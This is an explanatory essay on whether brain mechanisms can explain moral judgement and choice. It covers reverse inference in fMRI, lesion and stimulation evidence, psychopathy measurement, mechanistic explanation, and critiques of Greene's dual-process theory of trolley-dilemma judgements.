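# Whether human moral judgement and choice can be explained by mechanisms in the brain

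## The question and the background needed to follow it

Moral neuroscience is the study of how brains produce moral judgements and choices. A moral judgement is a verdict that an act or a person is right, wrong, good or bad. A moral choice is a decision about how to act when other people's welfare is at stake. Over the past few decades, researchers have examined patients with brain damage, scanned volunteers while they judged imaginary killings, and taken mobile scanners into prisons. They have identified many of the processes that take part when people judge and choose. It is harder to tell whether those processes amount to a mechanism, meaning parts and activities organised so that together they produce the judgement or the choice. It is harder still to tell whether such a mechanism would explain why people differ.

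Suppose a grandmother leaves money in a fund for a six-year-old's education. A trustee manages it alone and could take some of the money with little chance of anyone noticing before the child turns eighteen. A loyal trustee never considers it. A calculating trustee weighs the sum against the risk of getting caught, and takes the money when the odds look good. Both have brains that learn, predict, compare options and move the body. A complete account of how brains do all that could be true of both trustees and still leave open why the child's future matters to one rather than the other. Questions of this form, "why this rather than that?", are called contrastive.

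### Judging, being moved, choosing

The trustee's judgement that taking the money is wrong is distinct from the motivation it creates and from what the trustee then does. These three are easy to confuse, and they can fail to match in several ways.

The calculating trustee may agree without hesitation that stealing from a child is wrong, yet feel no motivation to leave the money alone. Philosophers call such a person an amoralist, and they disagree about whether one could exist. Motivational internalists hold that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something must be moved to do it, at least a little. Externalists deny this, and Bromwich (2013) notes that they cite everyday examples such as psychopaths and depressives. Depression is perhaps the easier case to accept. A deeply depressed trustee can see that she ought to move the fund out of a failing investment and feel no motivation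 to do so. An internalist can reply that the calculating trustee knows which acts other people call wrong but makes no moral judgement of his own. Experiments on whether people with psychopathy grasp moral rules are relevant to that reply.

A person can also be moved by a moral judgement and still act against it. A trustee with gambling debts may think the theft wrong, feel some motivation to resist, take the money anyway and lie awake afterwards. May, Workman and colleagues note in *The Neuroscience of Moral Judgment* that many people lie, cheat and steal, then feel guilty because they believe such acts are immoral. Another trustee may be so fond of the child that she wants to keep the fund whole, without ever considering whether theft is wrong. She is then motivated to act in line with a moral judgement she has not made.

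A trustee who expects an audit next month may leave the money alone without thinking about right and wrong, and his bank statements will look exactly like the loyal trustee's. If the loyal trustee never considers taking the money, in a sense she makes no choice. This is awkward for experimenters, because showing her the option on a screen changes her situation, and the experiment then records her refusal as one more decision.

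The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) sets out a dispute that partly determines where an investigator should look for the difference between the trustees. On the Humean theory of motivation, a belief never moves anyone without a desire. Two people could then share the belief that theft is wrong and differ only in what they want, so the investigator would look at how their brains assign value. Anti-Humeans think a moral belief can itself give rise to motivation, and they trace a failure to be moved to a failure of understanding. If they are right, the calculating trustee has missed something about the child's situation or about what it requires of him. Humeans object that people with the same beliefs should then be equally moved, and they don't seem to be. Some anti-Humeans answer that the beliefs are not really the same, because a moral belief reliably moves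 a person only when it is tied to a fuller understanding of how to live. The Humean theory is probably still the more popular. Brain data alone will not settle the dispute, since each side can describe an unmoved trustee in its own terms.

### Brain areas and methods

Five brain areas come up again and again in this research:

- The ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, combines considerations into an overall value.
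- The amygdala, a pair of almond-shaped structures deep in the temporal lobes, helps people to learn and signal what matters, including threats and other people's distress.
- The striatum, a group of structures deep in the brain, responds to reward and helps to select actions.
- The temporoparietal junction (TPJ), towards the back and side of the brain, becomes active when people think about what others believe and intend.
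- The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (dlPFC), an upper outer part of the frontal lobes, helps people to apply rules and control their responses.

None of these areas works only on moral problems, which complicates almost everything that researchers would like to conclude from them.

Most of the evidence since 2000 comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks oxygen in the blood, not the firing of nerve cells. When nerve cells work harder, blood flow normally rises by more than the extra oxygen they consume, and the scanner detects the surplus. In *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption by measuring oxygen consumption separately in 40 healthy people who did mental arithmetic and recalled events from their lives. Where the signal rose during arithmetic, blood flow went up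 by 6.5% and oxygen consumption by 3.1%, much as the standard account predicts. But in about 40% of the voxels (the small cubes into which a scan divides the brain) with a significant change in signal, oxygen consumption moved in the opposite direction to the signal. Drops in the signal look particularly hard to interpret. The mismatch was especially common in the default mode network, a set of regions that moral dilemmas also engage. Epp and colleagues did not use moral tasks, so their data don't show which moral findings are affected.

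Even a perfect signal would show only a correlation between brain activity and a choice. In a typical fMRI experiment, the researcher changes what volunteers see or do and measures their brain activity. An area that becomes more active might be producing the choice, suppressing a competing impulse, or accompanying the choice without contributing to it.

Brain damage gives better evidence of cause. If patients who have lost a region also lose an ability, the region was probably necessary for that ability and not merely involved in it. *Lesion mapping in neuropsychological research* (Moore, Demeyere and colleagues, 2023) treats this as the main advantage of studying lesions. But strokes and tumours do not follow anatomical boundaries, they disturb distant regions connected to the damaged one, and researchers rarely tested the patient beforehand. A region may also be necessary for moral choices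 only because it is needed for choices in general. May and colleagues report that patients with vmPFC damage generally give normal answers about what someone should do in a hypothetical dilemma, yet struggle to decide what to do themselves. They have the same trouble with card games and with where to eat dinner. Such damage might well stop the loyal trustee from managing the fund properly, but that would not explain why she cared about it.

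Brain stimulation allows a cleaner test because a researcher can briefly disrupt or excite a region, for example with magnetic pulses through the scalp, and compare the same person's answers with and without the stimulation. If the answers change, and stimulating another region does not change them, then activity in the first region affected the answers.

Computational models describe choices compactly and often predict new ones. A researcher offers someone dozens of choices, say between various sums of money and various amounts of pain for a stranger, and finds the numbers that best reproduce the answers. One such number, harm aversion, measures how much weight the person gives to pain against money. The drift-diffusion model also uses the time people take, and treats a decision as noisy evidence that builds up until it reaches a threshold. A good fit does not show that the brain carries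 out the same calculation, or why a person has a particular number. The trustee who fears an audit and the one who loves the child could have the same number, unless the experimenter also varied the chance of getting caught.

### Why an active area does not identify a mental process

If we scanned both trustees while they thought about emptying the fund, and the amygdala responded in each, we could not conclude that both felt distress on the child's behalf. The calculating trustee's amygdala might be responding to the thought of prison. Russell Poldrack used the name "reverse inference" for reasoning from activity in a brain area to the mental process that supposedly caused it. The ordinary inference goes from a process to an area. For example, when people see fearful faces, the amygdala responds. The reverse is a fallacy unless nothing else activates the area, and many other things do. *Prestige,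 Pride, and Belief*, a 2026 review, links the amygdala to threat, salience, novelty, learning and social rank, and the vmPFC to value, thoughts about oneself, moral judgement and planning.

The inference is weak rather than worthless, and Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, worked out how weak in one case. Let X be a mental process and Z activity in some area. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of the process once the activity has been seen:

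P(X | Z) = P(Z | X) P(X) / [P(Z | X) P(X) + P(Z | not X) P(not X)]

How strongly activity in a brain area suggests a mental process depends on how much more often the area is active with the process than without it, and on how likely the process was to begin with. Poldrack searched a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons for activity in Broca's area, which textbooks associate with language. The area was active in 166 of 869 language comparisons (19%) and 199 of 2,353 others (8%). A researcher who initially thought it 50% likely that a task involved language could raise that to 69% on seeing the activity. This multiplies the odds by 2.3, which by convention counts as weak evidence. A researcher who started at 20% would reach only about 36%. The evidence was stronger for smaller areas. Activity in a cube of tissue 4 mm wide multiplied the odds by 4.5, compared with only 1.7 for a cube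 40 mm wide, and many of the regions that researchers name in their conclusions are large.

Poldrack advised bringing in other evidence, and took his example from moral psychology. Joshua Greene and colleagues had scanned people who were considering moral dilemmas, and took activity in the medial prefrontal cortex and two other regions as a sign of emotion. They also timed the answers. People who approved of acts such as pushing someone off a bridge to save several others took longer to answer than people who disapproved, as if they had to overcome some resistance. Poldrack thought the scans and timings together were stronger evidence than the scans alone, provided the delay does reflect such resistance. May and colleagues describe a later analysis that weakened this support by finding that a handful of the roughly 60 dilemmas had driven the timing result. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous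 Evidence*, a 2025 critique of Greene's dual-process theory (the view that moral judgements come from competing automatic and controlled processes), still lists reverse inference among the theory's main faults.

### Psychopathy and how psychologists measure it

The calculating trustee brings to mind psychopathy, a personality pattern of callousness, deceit, lack of remorse, impulsiveness and rule-breaking. In the 1940s, the psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley defined it by a lack of feeling behind an outwardly normal and often charming manner. He distinguished it from criminality, since some people who fitted the description would never break the law. Robert Hare drew on Cleckley's account for the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), published in 1991 and now the standard instrument. But Hare developed it with prisoners, and Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues (2021) point out in *Prevalence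 of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* that it gives criminality more weight than Cleckley did.

A trained rater interviews the person, reads the institutional files, and scores each of 20 items as 0 (no evidence of the trait), 1 (some evidence) or 2 (pervasive evidence), for a total between 0 and 40. *Cortical Structure in Relation to Empathy and Psychopathy in 800 Incarcerated Men* (Radecki, Maurer and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual division of the items: eight measure interpersonal and affective traits such as reduced empathy, ten measure an impulsive and antisocial way of life, and two belong to neither group. American researchers usually classify a person as psychopathic at 30 points or more, while in Europe the cut-off is often 25. In *Social preferences and psychopathy in a sample of male prisoners*, a 2024 pilot study of 35 men, one man scored 30 or more and four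 others scored between 25 and 29, so using the lower cut-off would raise the number classified as psychopathic from one to five.

Someone can be about as callous as the checklist allows and still fall short of the American cut-off of 30. If the trustee gets the full 16 points for interpersonal and affective traits, and 4 more for the two leftover items, he has 20. He still needs 10 points for impulsiveness, irresponsibility and antisocial conduct, and a patient embezzler with an orderly life and no record may not have them.

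Psychopathy also differs from antisocial personality disorder, the nearest diagnosis in the American psychiatric manual, the DSM. That diagnosis rests mainly on behaviour: a persistent disregard for other people's rights, in an adult who already had serious conduct problems as a child. Chinchilla, Reidy and Kosson (2026), in *Psychopathy is a neglected public health problem*, reject the manual's description of the two as synonymous, because many people with the disorder are not high in psychopathic traits and a small minority of people with those traits do not have the disorder. They conservatively estimate that a third of people with the disorder are high in psychopathic traits. A stricter test can give a lower figure. In *A prospective, longitudinal, study of men with borderline personality disorder* (2017), only 12% of the men who had antisocial but not borderline personality disorder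 scored 30 or more on the PCL-R, although that group was small.

Estimates of how common psychopathy is depend heavily on who measures it and with which instrument. Sanz-García and colleagues pooled 15 studies of 11,497 adults outside prisons and clinics and estimated a rate of 4.5%. Studies that used the PCL-R or its shorter version gave a rate of 1.2%, with a confidence interval from zero to 3.7%, while studies that used other instruments, mostly questionnaires, gave 5.4%. The rate was 7.9% for men and 2.9% for women. It was 12.9% for employees of certain companies and professional organisations, but that figure comes from three studies with 668 people in total. Rates in prison are far higher. In the North American norm samples in Hare's PCL-R manual, 15.7% of male prisoners and 10.3% of female prisoners scored 30 or more.

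All these percentages depend on where a cut-off is placed on a scale that has no obvious break. The evidence that Sanz-García and colleagues review, including statistical tests designed to detect a separate category of person, mostly favours treating psychopathy as a matter of degree. "Psychopathic traits" is the usual term for the same features measured along that scale, often by questionnaire, in people who need not meet any cut-off. A man who scores 31 is not a different kind of person from a man who scores 29, and people with lower scores can also steal from a child's fund. Many studies nonetheless compare the two ends of the scale. Among their 804 prisoners, Radecki and colleagues compared 178 men who scored 30 or more with 289 who scored 20 or less. The other 337, the largest group, scored in between.

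## What a mechanistic explanation would have to show

Biologists usually regard a process as explained once they can describe the mechanism that produces it. *Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to an end. This is one of the three definitions philosophers cite most, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*. The entities are the parts, and the activities are what the parts do, such as binding, bending or repelling. Organisation means where the parts are, the order in which they act and how fast they act.

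Their main example is the sodium channel, a protein in the membrane of a nerve cell. At rest, the inside of the cell is about 70 millivolts more negative than the outside. When a spreading electrical change reaches the channel, it repels positively charged coils in the protein, which turn and open a pore. Other loops of the protein move into the pore, and their charges let only sodium through. Sodium ions then flow in and make the inside of the cell positive. At every stage we can see why the next one follows.

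Machamer and colleagues call an account a sketch if scientists can't name the activity that leads from one stage to the next. One of their examples is a diagram of protein synthesis that the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew in 1953. It showed where the cell assembles proteins and where the energy comes from, but it had no step that put the amino acids, the building blocks of a protein, in order. It could help explain how a cell makes protein, but not why it makes one protein rather than another. An account of the trustees' brains could likewise include every step except the one that settles whether the child's future counts.

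A mechanistic explanation must also exclude parts that don't contribute to what it explains. In an example from *Beyond Componential Constitution in the Brain*, a car's engine and accelerator help to explain how it speeds up, but its mud-flaps do not. Carl Craver proposed a test for identifying the relevant parts in *Explaining the Brain* (2007), which *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms* summarises. A component must be part of the whole, and an ideal intervention on either one must be able to change the other. Studies of brain damage and stimulation test whether changing a region changes the choice. Scanning studies test the other direction, by getting someone to choose and looking for a change in the region, so activity in a region meets at most one of the two intervention requirements.

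Baumgartner and Casini objected in 2017 that nobody could carry out this test as stated, because an ideal intervention has to change one thing independently of the other, and nobody can do that with a whole and its own part. Craver, Glennan and Povich responded to critics of this kind in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*. The dispute probably matters less in the laboratory, because an experimenter doesn't have to intervene on "choosing" as such. She can change what the trustee hears about the child and look for an effect in the temporoparietal junction. Then she can disrupt that area and see whether that information still changes what the trustee does.

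### Marr's three levels

David Marr, who studied vision, argued that we can understand a system that processes information at three levels. The computational level concerns what problem the system solves and why. The algorithmic level concerns the procedure it follows, and the implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry out that procedure.

At the computational level, the two trustees may be solving different problems. The loyal trustee is working out how the fund can best serve the child, while the calculating trustee is working out how to gain as much as he can at a tolerable risk. If so, they could use identical mechanisms and still use the money differently.

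At the algorithmic level, one possible procedure is to take the money only if

m − pL − wh > 0

where m is the sum, p the chance of getting caught, L the loss that would follow, h the harm to the child, and w the weight that the trustee gives to that harm. Suppose the sum is $10,000, the chance of getting caught is 5%, and getting caught would cost $100,000. Then the theft is worth $5,000 to someone who gives the child no weight. If the harm to the child amounts to $10,000, any trustee with a w above 0.5 leaves the money alone. Harm aversion is a weight of this general kind.

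Another procedure is to exclude theft by rule before weighing the remaining options. In ordinary times, both procedures produce the same bank statements. But if the child suddenly needs an operation that only the fund could pay for in time, and the grandmother's terms forbid spending the money that way, a trustee who weighs harm might break the terms, while one who follows the rule would not.

At the level of implementation, an investigator asks which brain tissue carries out the procedure. The role of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) in combining considerations would fit the weighing procedure fairly well, but it doesn't rule out the other procedure.

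Knowing what task a brain performs seldom settles which procedure it uses, and knowing the procedure seldom settles which circuits carry it out. *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues, 2017) reports that barn owls and gerbils both locate sounds, but with different procedures and circuits. Two equally loyal trustees might also differ in the procedures and circuits behind their loyalty.

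### The choice, the chooser and the difference between two people

All of these answers describe a trustee as she is on the day she decides. Machamer and colleagues note that a mechanism's starting conditions may result from earlier processes, but that scientists typically treat them as a fixed starting point. This does no harm when explaining a sodium channel. But the trustee's starting conditions include the weight she gives to the child's future, which is what we wanted to understand. The ethologist Niko Tinbergen distinguished four questions about a behaviour: how it works, how it develops in an individual, what it is for, and how it evolved.

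The effects of a problem in a brain region can depend on when it arose. In *Moral Rationalism on the Brain*, May points out that adults who suffer damage to the vmPFC have trouble with decisions but don't generally become callous. He interprets the evidence on psychopathy as showing that the vmPFC and the amygdala never develop properly. A description of only which region works badly now could miss that difference.

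In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) conjecture that the rules by which brains develop and learn may be far easier to understand than the brains that result. They draw a comparison with artificial networks. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network remains hard to interpret. If they are right, an account of how the loyal trustee came to care might be simpler than a full description of her brain. But both trustees presumably learned by much the same rules, so the account would also have to include what each of them started with and what happened to them.

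Contrastive questions in general raise this difficulty, as an example from the history of protein synthesis shows. In 1954, James Watson proposed that RNA contained holes of different shapes, each fitting a different amino acid, which would put the amino acids in order. The mechanism was intelligible, but biologists then found that the RNA in ribosomes, where most of the cell's RNA sits, was very similar across species whose DNA differed greatly. RNA that hardly varied was unlikely to have holes different enough to produce such different proteins. By the same reasoning, whatever the two trustees have in common cannot explain why one is loyal and the other is not, even if both need it to make their choices.

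Finding a difference in the brain, even one that causes a difference in behaviour, is only part of an explanation. People with Parkinson's disease move slowly, and they have lost dopamine, a chemical messenger, in a region deep in the brain. Medication that raises dopamine partly restores their speed, so the loss is a cause of the slowness. Krakauer and colleagues argue that this still doesn't explain why losing dopamine makes people slow rather than weak or clumsy. Behavioural experiments suggested that the patients' implicit trade-off between effort and accuracy had shifted, leaving them less motivated to move fast. Researchers then found cells in the striatum of mice whose activity tracked the vigour of movement, and suppressing those cells made the movements less vigorous.

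The opposite mistake is to explain behaviour by a difference that only redescribes it. If a researcher infers a low w from the calculating trustee's thefts, and then explains the thefts by his low w, her explanation is circular. w becomes informative once it predicts other behaviour, such as what he does when his choice could cause a stranger pain.

### Testing the methods on a microprocessor

Neuroscientists can't easily tell whether their methods could find a mechanism in the brain, because nobody knows the right answer to check the results against. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the methods on a machine that engineers understand completely. They chose the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I, which is almost identical to the one in an early Atari games console. They had the full wiring diagram of its 3,510 transistors and a simulation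 that gave the state of every transistor at every moment. Its "behaviours" were the first ten seconds of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" reports a lesion study of a simulated chip, in which each transistor was disabled in turn to see whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each of three video games. Disabling 1,565 of the transistors made no difference, and disabling any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. A further 200 were necessary for two games and 186 for just one. The transistors carry out simple operations, such as steps in adding numbers, and a game fails if it needs an operation that is missing, so a transistor that only Donkey Kong needs is not specialised for Donkey Kong. Similarly, a patient who lost only the ability to make moral choices need not have lost a part of the brain that specialised in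 them.

Recording activity also misled Jonas and Kording. Some transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, though none of the five they examined had any direct connection with it. When they averaged activity over patches of the chip, much as fMRI does with brain tissue, they saw rhythms like those of real brains, but these were by-products of the computation.

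The methods recovered some true facts about the chip. A statistical summary of all the transistors' activity picked out the clock and the signal that switches the chip between reading and writing memory. An analysis of which patches of the chip predicted activity in others found only some of the real connections. But no method revealed what many undergraduates learn in a computing course, that the chip works by fetching an instruction from memory, decoding it, carrying it out and moving on to the next.

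Jonas and Kording caution that brains, unlike the chip, are noisy, run many processes in parallel, and are products of evolution. They also think that better experiments would have helped. The lesions would have been easier to interpret if they had made the chip repeat a single operation, and they could have looked for an adder if they had known that processors contain them. Because brain functions often depend on several parts acting together, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, disabled the parts of a small game-playing network both singly and in combination, and compared the results. *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, a commentary from Stanford, is less hopeful about applying the engineer's approach to brains. An engineer could describe a chip module by module, but nobody knows what the brain's modules are, or whether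 it has that kind of hierarchy.

### Whether the study of behaviour has to come first

Krakauer and colleagues think the microprocessor study went wrong before the analysis began. Nobody was playing the games, so the "behaviour" was ten seconds of a machine starting up. They would have started by studying what moves on the screen, what earns points and how the game responds to the joystick, and then asked how the chip makes this happen. Marr had made a similar point when he compared studying only neurons to understand perception with studying only feathers to understand flight.

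Krakauer and colleagues argue that neuroscientists should usually break behaviour down into its component processes before looking for those processes in the brain. Otherwise they fall back on verbs such as "underlies", "mediates" or "is involved in", which restate a correlation or a cause as if it were an explanation. Their best example is mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it watches another animal perform it. Many researchers concluded that these cells let the monkey understand the other's intention. But they had no separate behavioural evidence that the monkey understood anything, so this was another reverse inference, made from single cells.

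According to the Association for Psychological Science's *If Neuroscience Needs Behavior, What Does Behavioral Science Need?*, this seemed obvious to most psychologists, but neuroscientists immediately began arguing about it. A fair reply is that different procedures can produce the same behaviour, as with the trustee who weighs harm and the one who follows a rule. A clever experimenter can tell those two apart, but there may be other procedures she hasn't thought of.

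*How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (Whittington and Dorrell, 2026) makes a version of this reply, which also counts against the more pessimistic reading of the microprocessor study. The paper agrees that analysing the task is essential, but argues that recordings from single neurons can often reveal the method the brain uses. Neurons cannot fire at a negative rate, and firing uses energy. These two constraints push a network towards giving each neuron one job, so what a neuron responds to is a clue to the method. In one simulated task, a network had to sort four points into two classes. When a single measurement separated the classes widely, the network used two neurons to read that measurement. When the separation was small, it used four neurons, one for each point. Anyone looking at the individual neurons could therefore tell which method the network had learned.

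Whittington and Dorrell admit that their thesis is far from established and that it works best where researchers already know what the task is. It is hard to apply to moral neuroscience, because the field's fMRI data average over very many neurons and researchers have no agreed description of the problem a person solves when she decides whether to rob a child.

### Four tests

These arguments suggest four questions to ask of any proposed explanation of moral judgement or choice.

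1. Does it name the parts and what they do? "The vmPFC is involved in moral choice" names a part but no activity. "The vmPFC combines the harm to others with the gain to oneself" names both, and might turn out to be false.
2. Does it predict choices? It should predict new ones, in situations that the researchers did not use to build the account. This isn't sufficient, since the simulated microprocessor reproduced the state of every transistor and its users could still have had no idea how it worked.
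3. Does it survive intervention? If someone damages, stimulates or drugs the supposed part, choices should change in the way the account predicts, and interfering with an unrelated part should not have the same effect.
4. Does it say where the difference between people comes from? Critics argue that the known mechanisms fail here, and some add that a cause of the loyal trustee's choice is not the same thing as her reason for it. To pass, an account has to identify something that differs between the trustees, show how it leads one to take the money and the other to leave it, and trace how the two came to differ in that way.

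## Moral judgement: feeling, reasoning and the reading of intentions

The dual-process theory of Joshua Greene, a philosopher and psychologist, is the best-known attempt to name the parts of moral judgement and what they do. It began with a puzzle about runaway trolleys. In the switch dilemma, a trolley is about to kill five people, and you can divert it onto a side track where it will kill one. Most people approve of diverting it. In the footbridge dilemma, you are standing on a bridge above the track beside a large stranger, and the only way to stop the trolley is to push him into its path. Most people disapprove of pushing him, although this would also kill one person to save five.

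It is hard to find a principle that justifies treating the two cases differently. One possible principle is that pushing the stranger uses him as a means, whereas the person on the side track just happens to be in the way. *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment* (Greene et al., 2001) describes a counterexample that philosophers had already devised, in which the side track loops back to the main one and the trolley would reach the five if the one person's body did not stop it. Diverting the trolley then uses that person as a means too, but most people still approve.

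### How dual-process theory explains the verdicts

Automatic processes are fast, effortless and unconscious, while controlled processes are slow, effortful and conscious. According to Greene, the thought of pushing a man to his death sets off a strong automatic reaction against doing it. People can also reason that five deaths are worse than one, but to approve of pushing they have to override the reaction, which takes time and effort, and most never do. The thought of throwing a switch sets off a weak reaction or none, so people usually judge by the number of deaths.

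Greene calls approval of the sacrifice a "utilitarian" judgement and disapproval a "deontological" one. Rehren (2024) explains in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction* that the labels refer to how someone would most naturally justify the verdict. A utilitarian judgement fits an impartial count of costs and benefits, and a deontological judgement fits an appeal to rights and duties. People can make either kind of judgement without knowing the moral theory it is named after.

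If the theory is right, dilemmas like the footbridge should engage emotional parts of the brain more than dilemmas like the switch. People with blunted emotions should approve of more sacrifices, and people too hurried or distracted to reason should approve of fewer.

### Scans of people judging dilemmas

Greene et al. scanned nine people while they judged 60 dilemmas, then repeated the experiment with nine others. Some dilemmas had no moral content, such as whether to travel by bus or train. Two coders had sorted the moral dilemmas into "personal" and "impersonal". In a personal dilemma, the proposed act would seriously injure particular people and did more than redirect an existing danger, such as throwing passengers off a sinking lifeboat. The other moral dilemmas, such as whether to keep the money in a lost wallet, counted as impersonal.

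Personal dilemmas produced more activity than the others in three areas that earlier studies had linked to emotion: the medial frontal gyrus, the posterior cingulate gyrus and the angular gyrus. They produced less activity in areas that help people hold information in mind. The second group showed nearly the same pattern.

The step from these active areas to emotion was a reverse inference, which later research has weakened. In a side experiment, five people read emotional words, many of them from the dilemmas, and the words had no significant effect on the areas thought to process emotion. Greene et al. reasonably concluded that emotive language alone could not explain their main result, but the finding also gives some reason to doubt that the areas respond to emotion as such. Researchers now assign most of them to the default mode network, which people use to remember events and imagine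 scenes. Greene later accepted that imagining explains these areas' response to personal dilemmas better than emotion does. The scanner also could not image the orbitofrontal cortex, which overlaps with the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), so the experiment missed tissue that later became central to the theory.

The timing evidence had a different flaw, because a few of the dilemmas accounted for the slower answers of people who approved of personal harms. One question was whether to murder an annoying architect. Kahane (2015) remarks in *Sidetracked by trolleys* that neither utilitarians nor their opponents would consider this acceptable. Nearly everyone quickly rejects such an act, so a few questions like this can make disapproval look fast on average, even if nobody has to overcome resistance to approve of a sacrifice in a genuine dilemma. Greene accepted in 2009 that his critics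 had overturned his interpretation of the timings, but replied that the theory had other support.

Greene, Nystrom and colleagues reported in *The neural bases of cognitive conflict and control in moral judgment* (2004) that difficult personal dilemmas engaged areas associated with abstract reasoning and control, including the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (dlPFC). *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation* (2017) describes an experiment in which people chose the utilitarian option less often in personal dilemmas when they received magnetic pulses to the right dlPFC 2.5 seconds into a decision. This fits the theory if the dlPFC helps to override the automatic reaction. But pulses to the right temporoparietal junction (TPJ) at the same moment also reduced utilitarian choices in impersonal dilemmas, where there should be little automatic reaction to override.

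### Patients who approve of more sacrifices

Brain damage provides better evidence that feelings help to cause these verdicts. In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) tested six people with damage to the vmPFC on both sides of the brain, acquired as adults. Their intelligence was normal, but their skin barely responded to disturbing pictures, and five of the six had severe deficits in empathy, embarrassment and guilt. The researchers compared them with twelve patients with damage elsewhere in the brain and twelve healthy people.

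Everyone answered 50 questions: 18 without moral content, 11 impersonal dilemmas and 21 personal ones. The vmPFC patients differed from the others only on the 13 personal dilemmas that divided opinion, such as whether to smother a baby to save a group of people. The patients' odds of approving these acts were 4.70 times those of the healthy group and 5.38 times those of the patients with other damage. If healthy people approved of such an act 40% of the time, odds 4.70 times as high would mean approval 76% of the time. On the other eight personal dilemmas, such as whether to abandon a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it, the comparison groups were practically unanimous in rejecting the act, and the vmPFC patients rejected all eight acts too.

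The groups were tiny, and the comparison with healthy people only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.05), but the vmPFC patients approved more often than either comparison group in every one of the 13 dilemmas. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients still know two rules, not to harm people and to save as many as possible, and answer like everyone else when only one applies. On their account, the patients lack the feeling that would normally weigh against the killing when the rules conflict.

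One reason to be careful with this result is that the questions took the form "Would you … in order to …?", which asks what someone would do, not whether it is right. Another is that vmPFC patients seem to have too much emotion in the ultimatum game. In this game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. vmPFC patients reject unfair offers more often than other people do. *The role of social cognition in decision making* (2008) argues that this makes a simple explanation in terms of altered emotion untenable. Koenigs and colleagues reply that the damage weakens guilt and compassion but also weakens control over anger, and that only the ultimatum game provokes anger. This is plausible, but it means that "less emotion" was too crude a description of what the patients had lost.

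*Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (2016) reports the opposite effect in patients with damage to the hippocampus, which people need for memory and for imagining scenes. These patients approved of fewer sacrifices than healthy people in the dilemmas that divide opinion. This is hard to explain if people recoil from pushing the stranger because they picture it vividly, since patients who struggle to picture it should presumably approve more often. Something besides feeling and calculation probably helps determine people's answers.

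### Whether the dilemmas measure concern for the greater good

In baby-smothering dilemmas, the person who smothers the baby typically also saves her own life. Kahane, drawing on work by Alejandro Rosas and Michael Koenigs, points out that several of the dilemmas that divide opinion have this element of self-interest. In others, the victim will die anyway or is partly to blame for the danger. A patient with vmPFC damage who approves of the killing may be thinking of his own survival, or may think that a doomed person has less to lose.

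Researchers can remove these features by writing better dilemmas, but Kahane thinks a more basic problem would remain. A utilitarian believes that we must always do whatever produces the most welfare, and that everyone's welfare counts equally. Very few of the people who would push the stranger believe anything like this. They would probably not kill fifty people to save fifty-one. Most of them think pushing is permissible, whereas a utilitarian thinks it is obligatory. Kahane and colleagues also found that approval of sacrifices was either unrelated or negatively related to impartial concern in other matters, such as willingness to give money to people in poor countries.

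He also disputes what the effort is for. Seeing that five is more than one takes no concentration, and a real utilitarian would face no dilemma. If approving of a sacrifice takes effort, he argues, people are more likely weighing a duty not to harm against a duty to help. Both duties belong to ordinary morality, in which most rules have exceptions when enough lives are at stake.

Paul Conway and colleagues replied in 2018 with a method called process dissociation. It adds dilemmas in which the harmful act would do more harm than good. Someone who doesn't mind harming people may approve in these cases too, while someone who cares about the outcome approves only when the harm saves more people than it hurts. Researchers compare the two sets of answers to score each tendency separately. Conway and colleagues found that people who approve of sacrifices tend to be both less concerned about causing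 harm and more concerned about the outcome. They also found that professional philosophers' answers did follow the division between utilitarians and their opponents.

This is a good answer to the claim that sacrificial dilemmas measure only callousness. But on this account callousness is still part of what they measure, so we cannot infer from a person's approval rate alone which tendency produced it. Wanting to save five lives rather than one also falls well short of equal concern for everybody.

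### Whether thinking harder changes the verdict

If controlled reasoning produces utilitarian judgements, people should make more of them when prompted to reason and fewer when reasoning is made harder. Rehren pooled the published English-language experiments that tested this, which covered 68 studies in 44 articles, with 109 effects and 14,003 people. Some researchers made volunteers memorise a pattern of dots while they judged. Others tired or stressed them beforehand, told them to think carefully or trust their gut, or limited their time.

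The pooled effect was g = 0.06 (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.12, p = 0.057), where g is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. With an effect this size, a random person from the group that reasoned more would give more utilitarian answers than a random person from the other group about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

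Even that estimate may be too high. Small studies with results against the theory were rarer than expected, which suggests that some went unpublished. One standard correction for this lowered the estimate to −0.02. Another lowered it to −0.11, though that method tends to overcorrect.

A defender might object that only personal dilemmas which divide opinion provide a proper test, but Rehren found an effect of just 0.05 in studies that used only those dilemmas. The manipulations may also have failed to change how people reasoned. Studies that checked for this and reported success showed a small but significant effect of 0.11. This is perhaps the best evidence for the theory in the analysis, but the effect did not differ significantly from that in other studies. If the manipulations mostly fail, these experiments can't support the theory either. A defender might also reply that sacrificial dilemmas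 are a bad measure of utilitarian judgement, but that would weaken the case for the theory too, because most of the evidence for it comes from such dilemmas.

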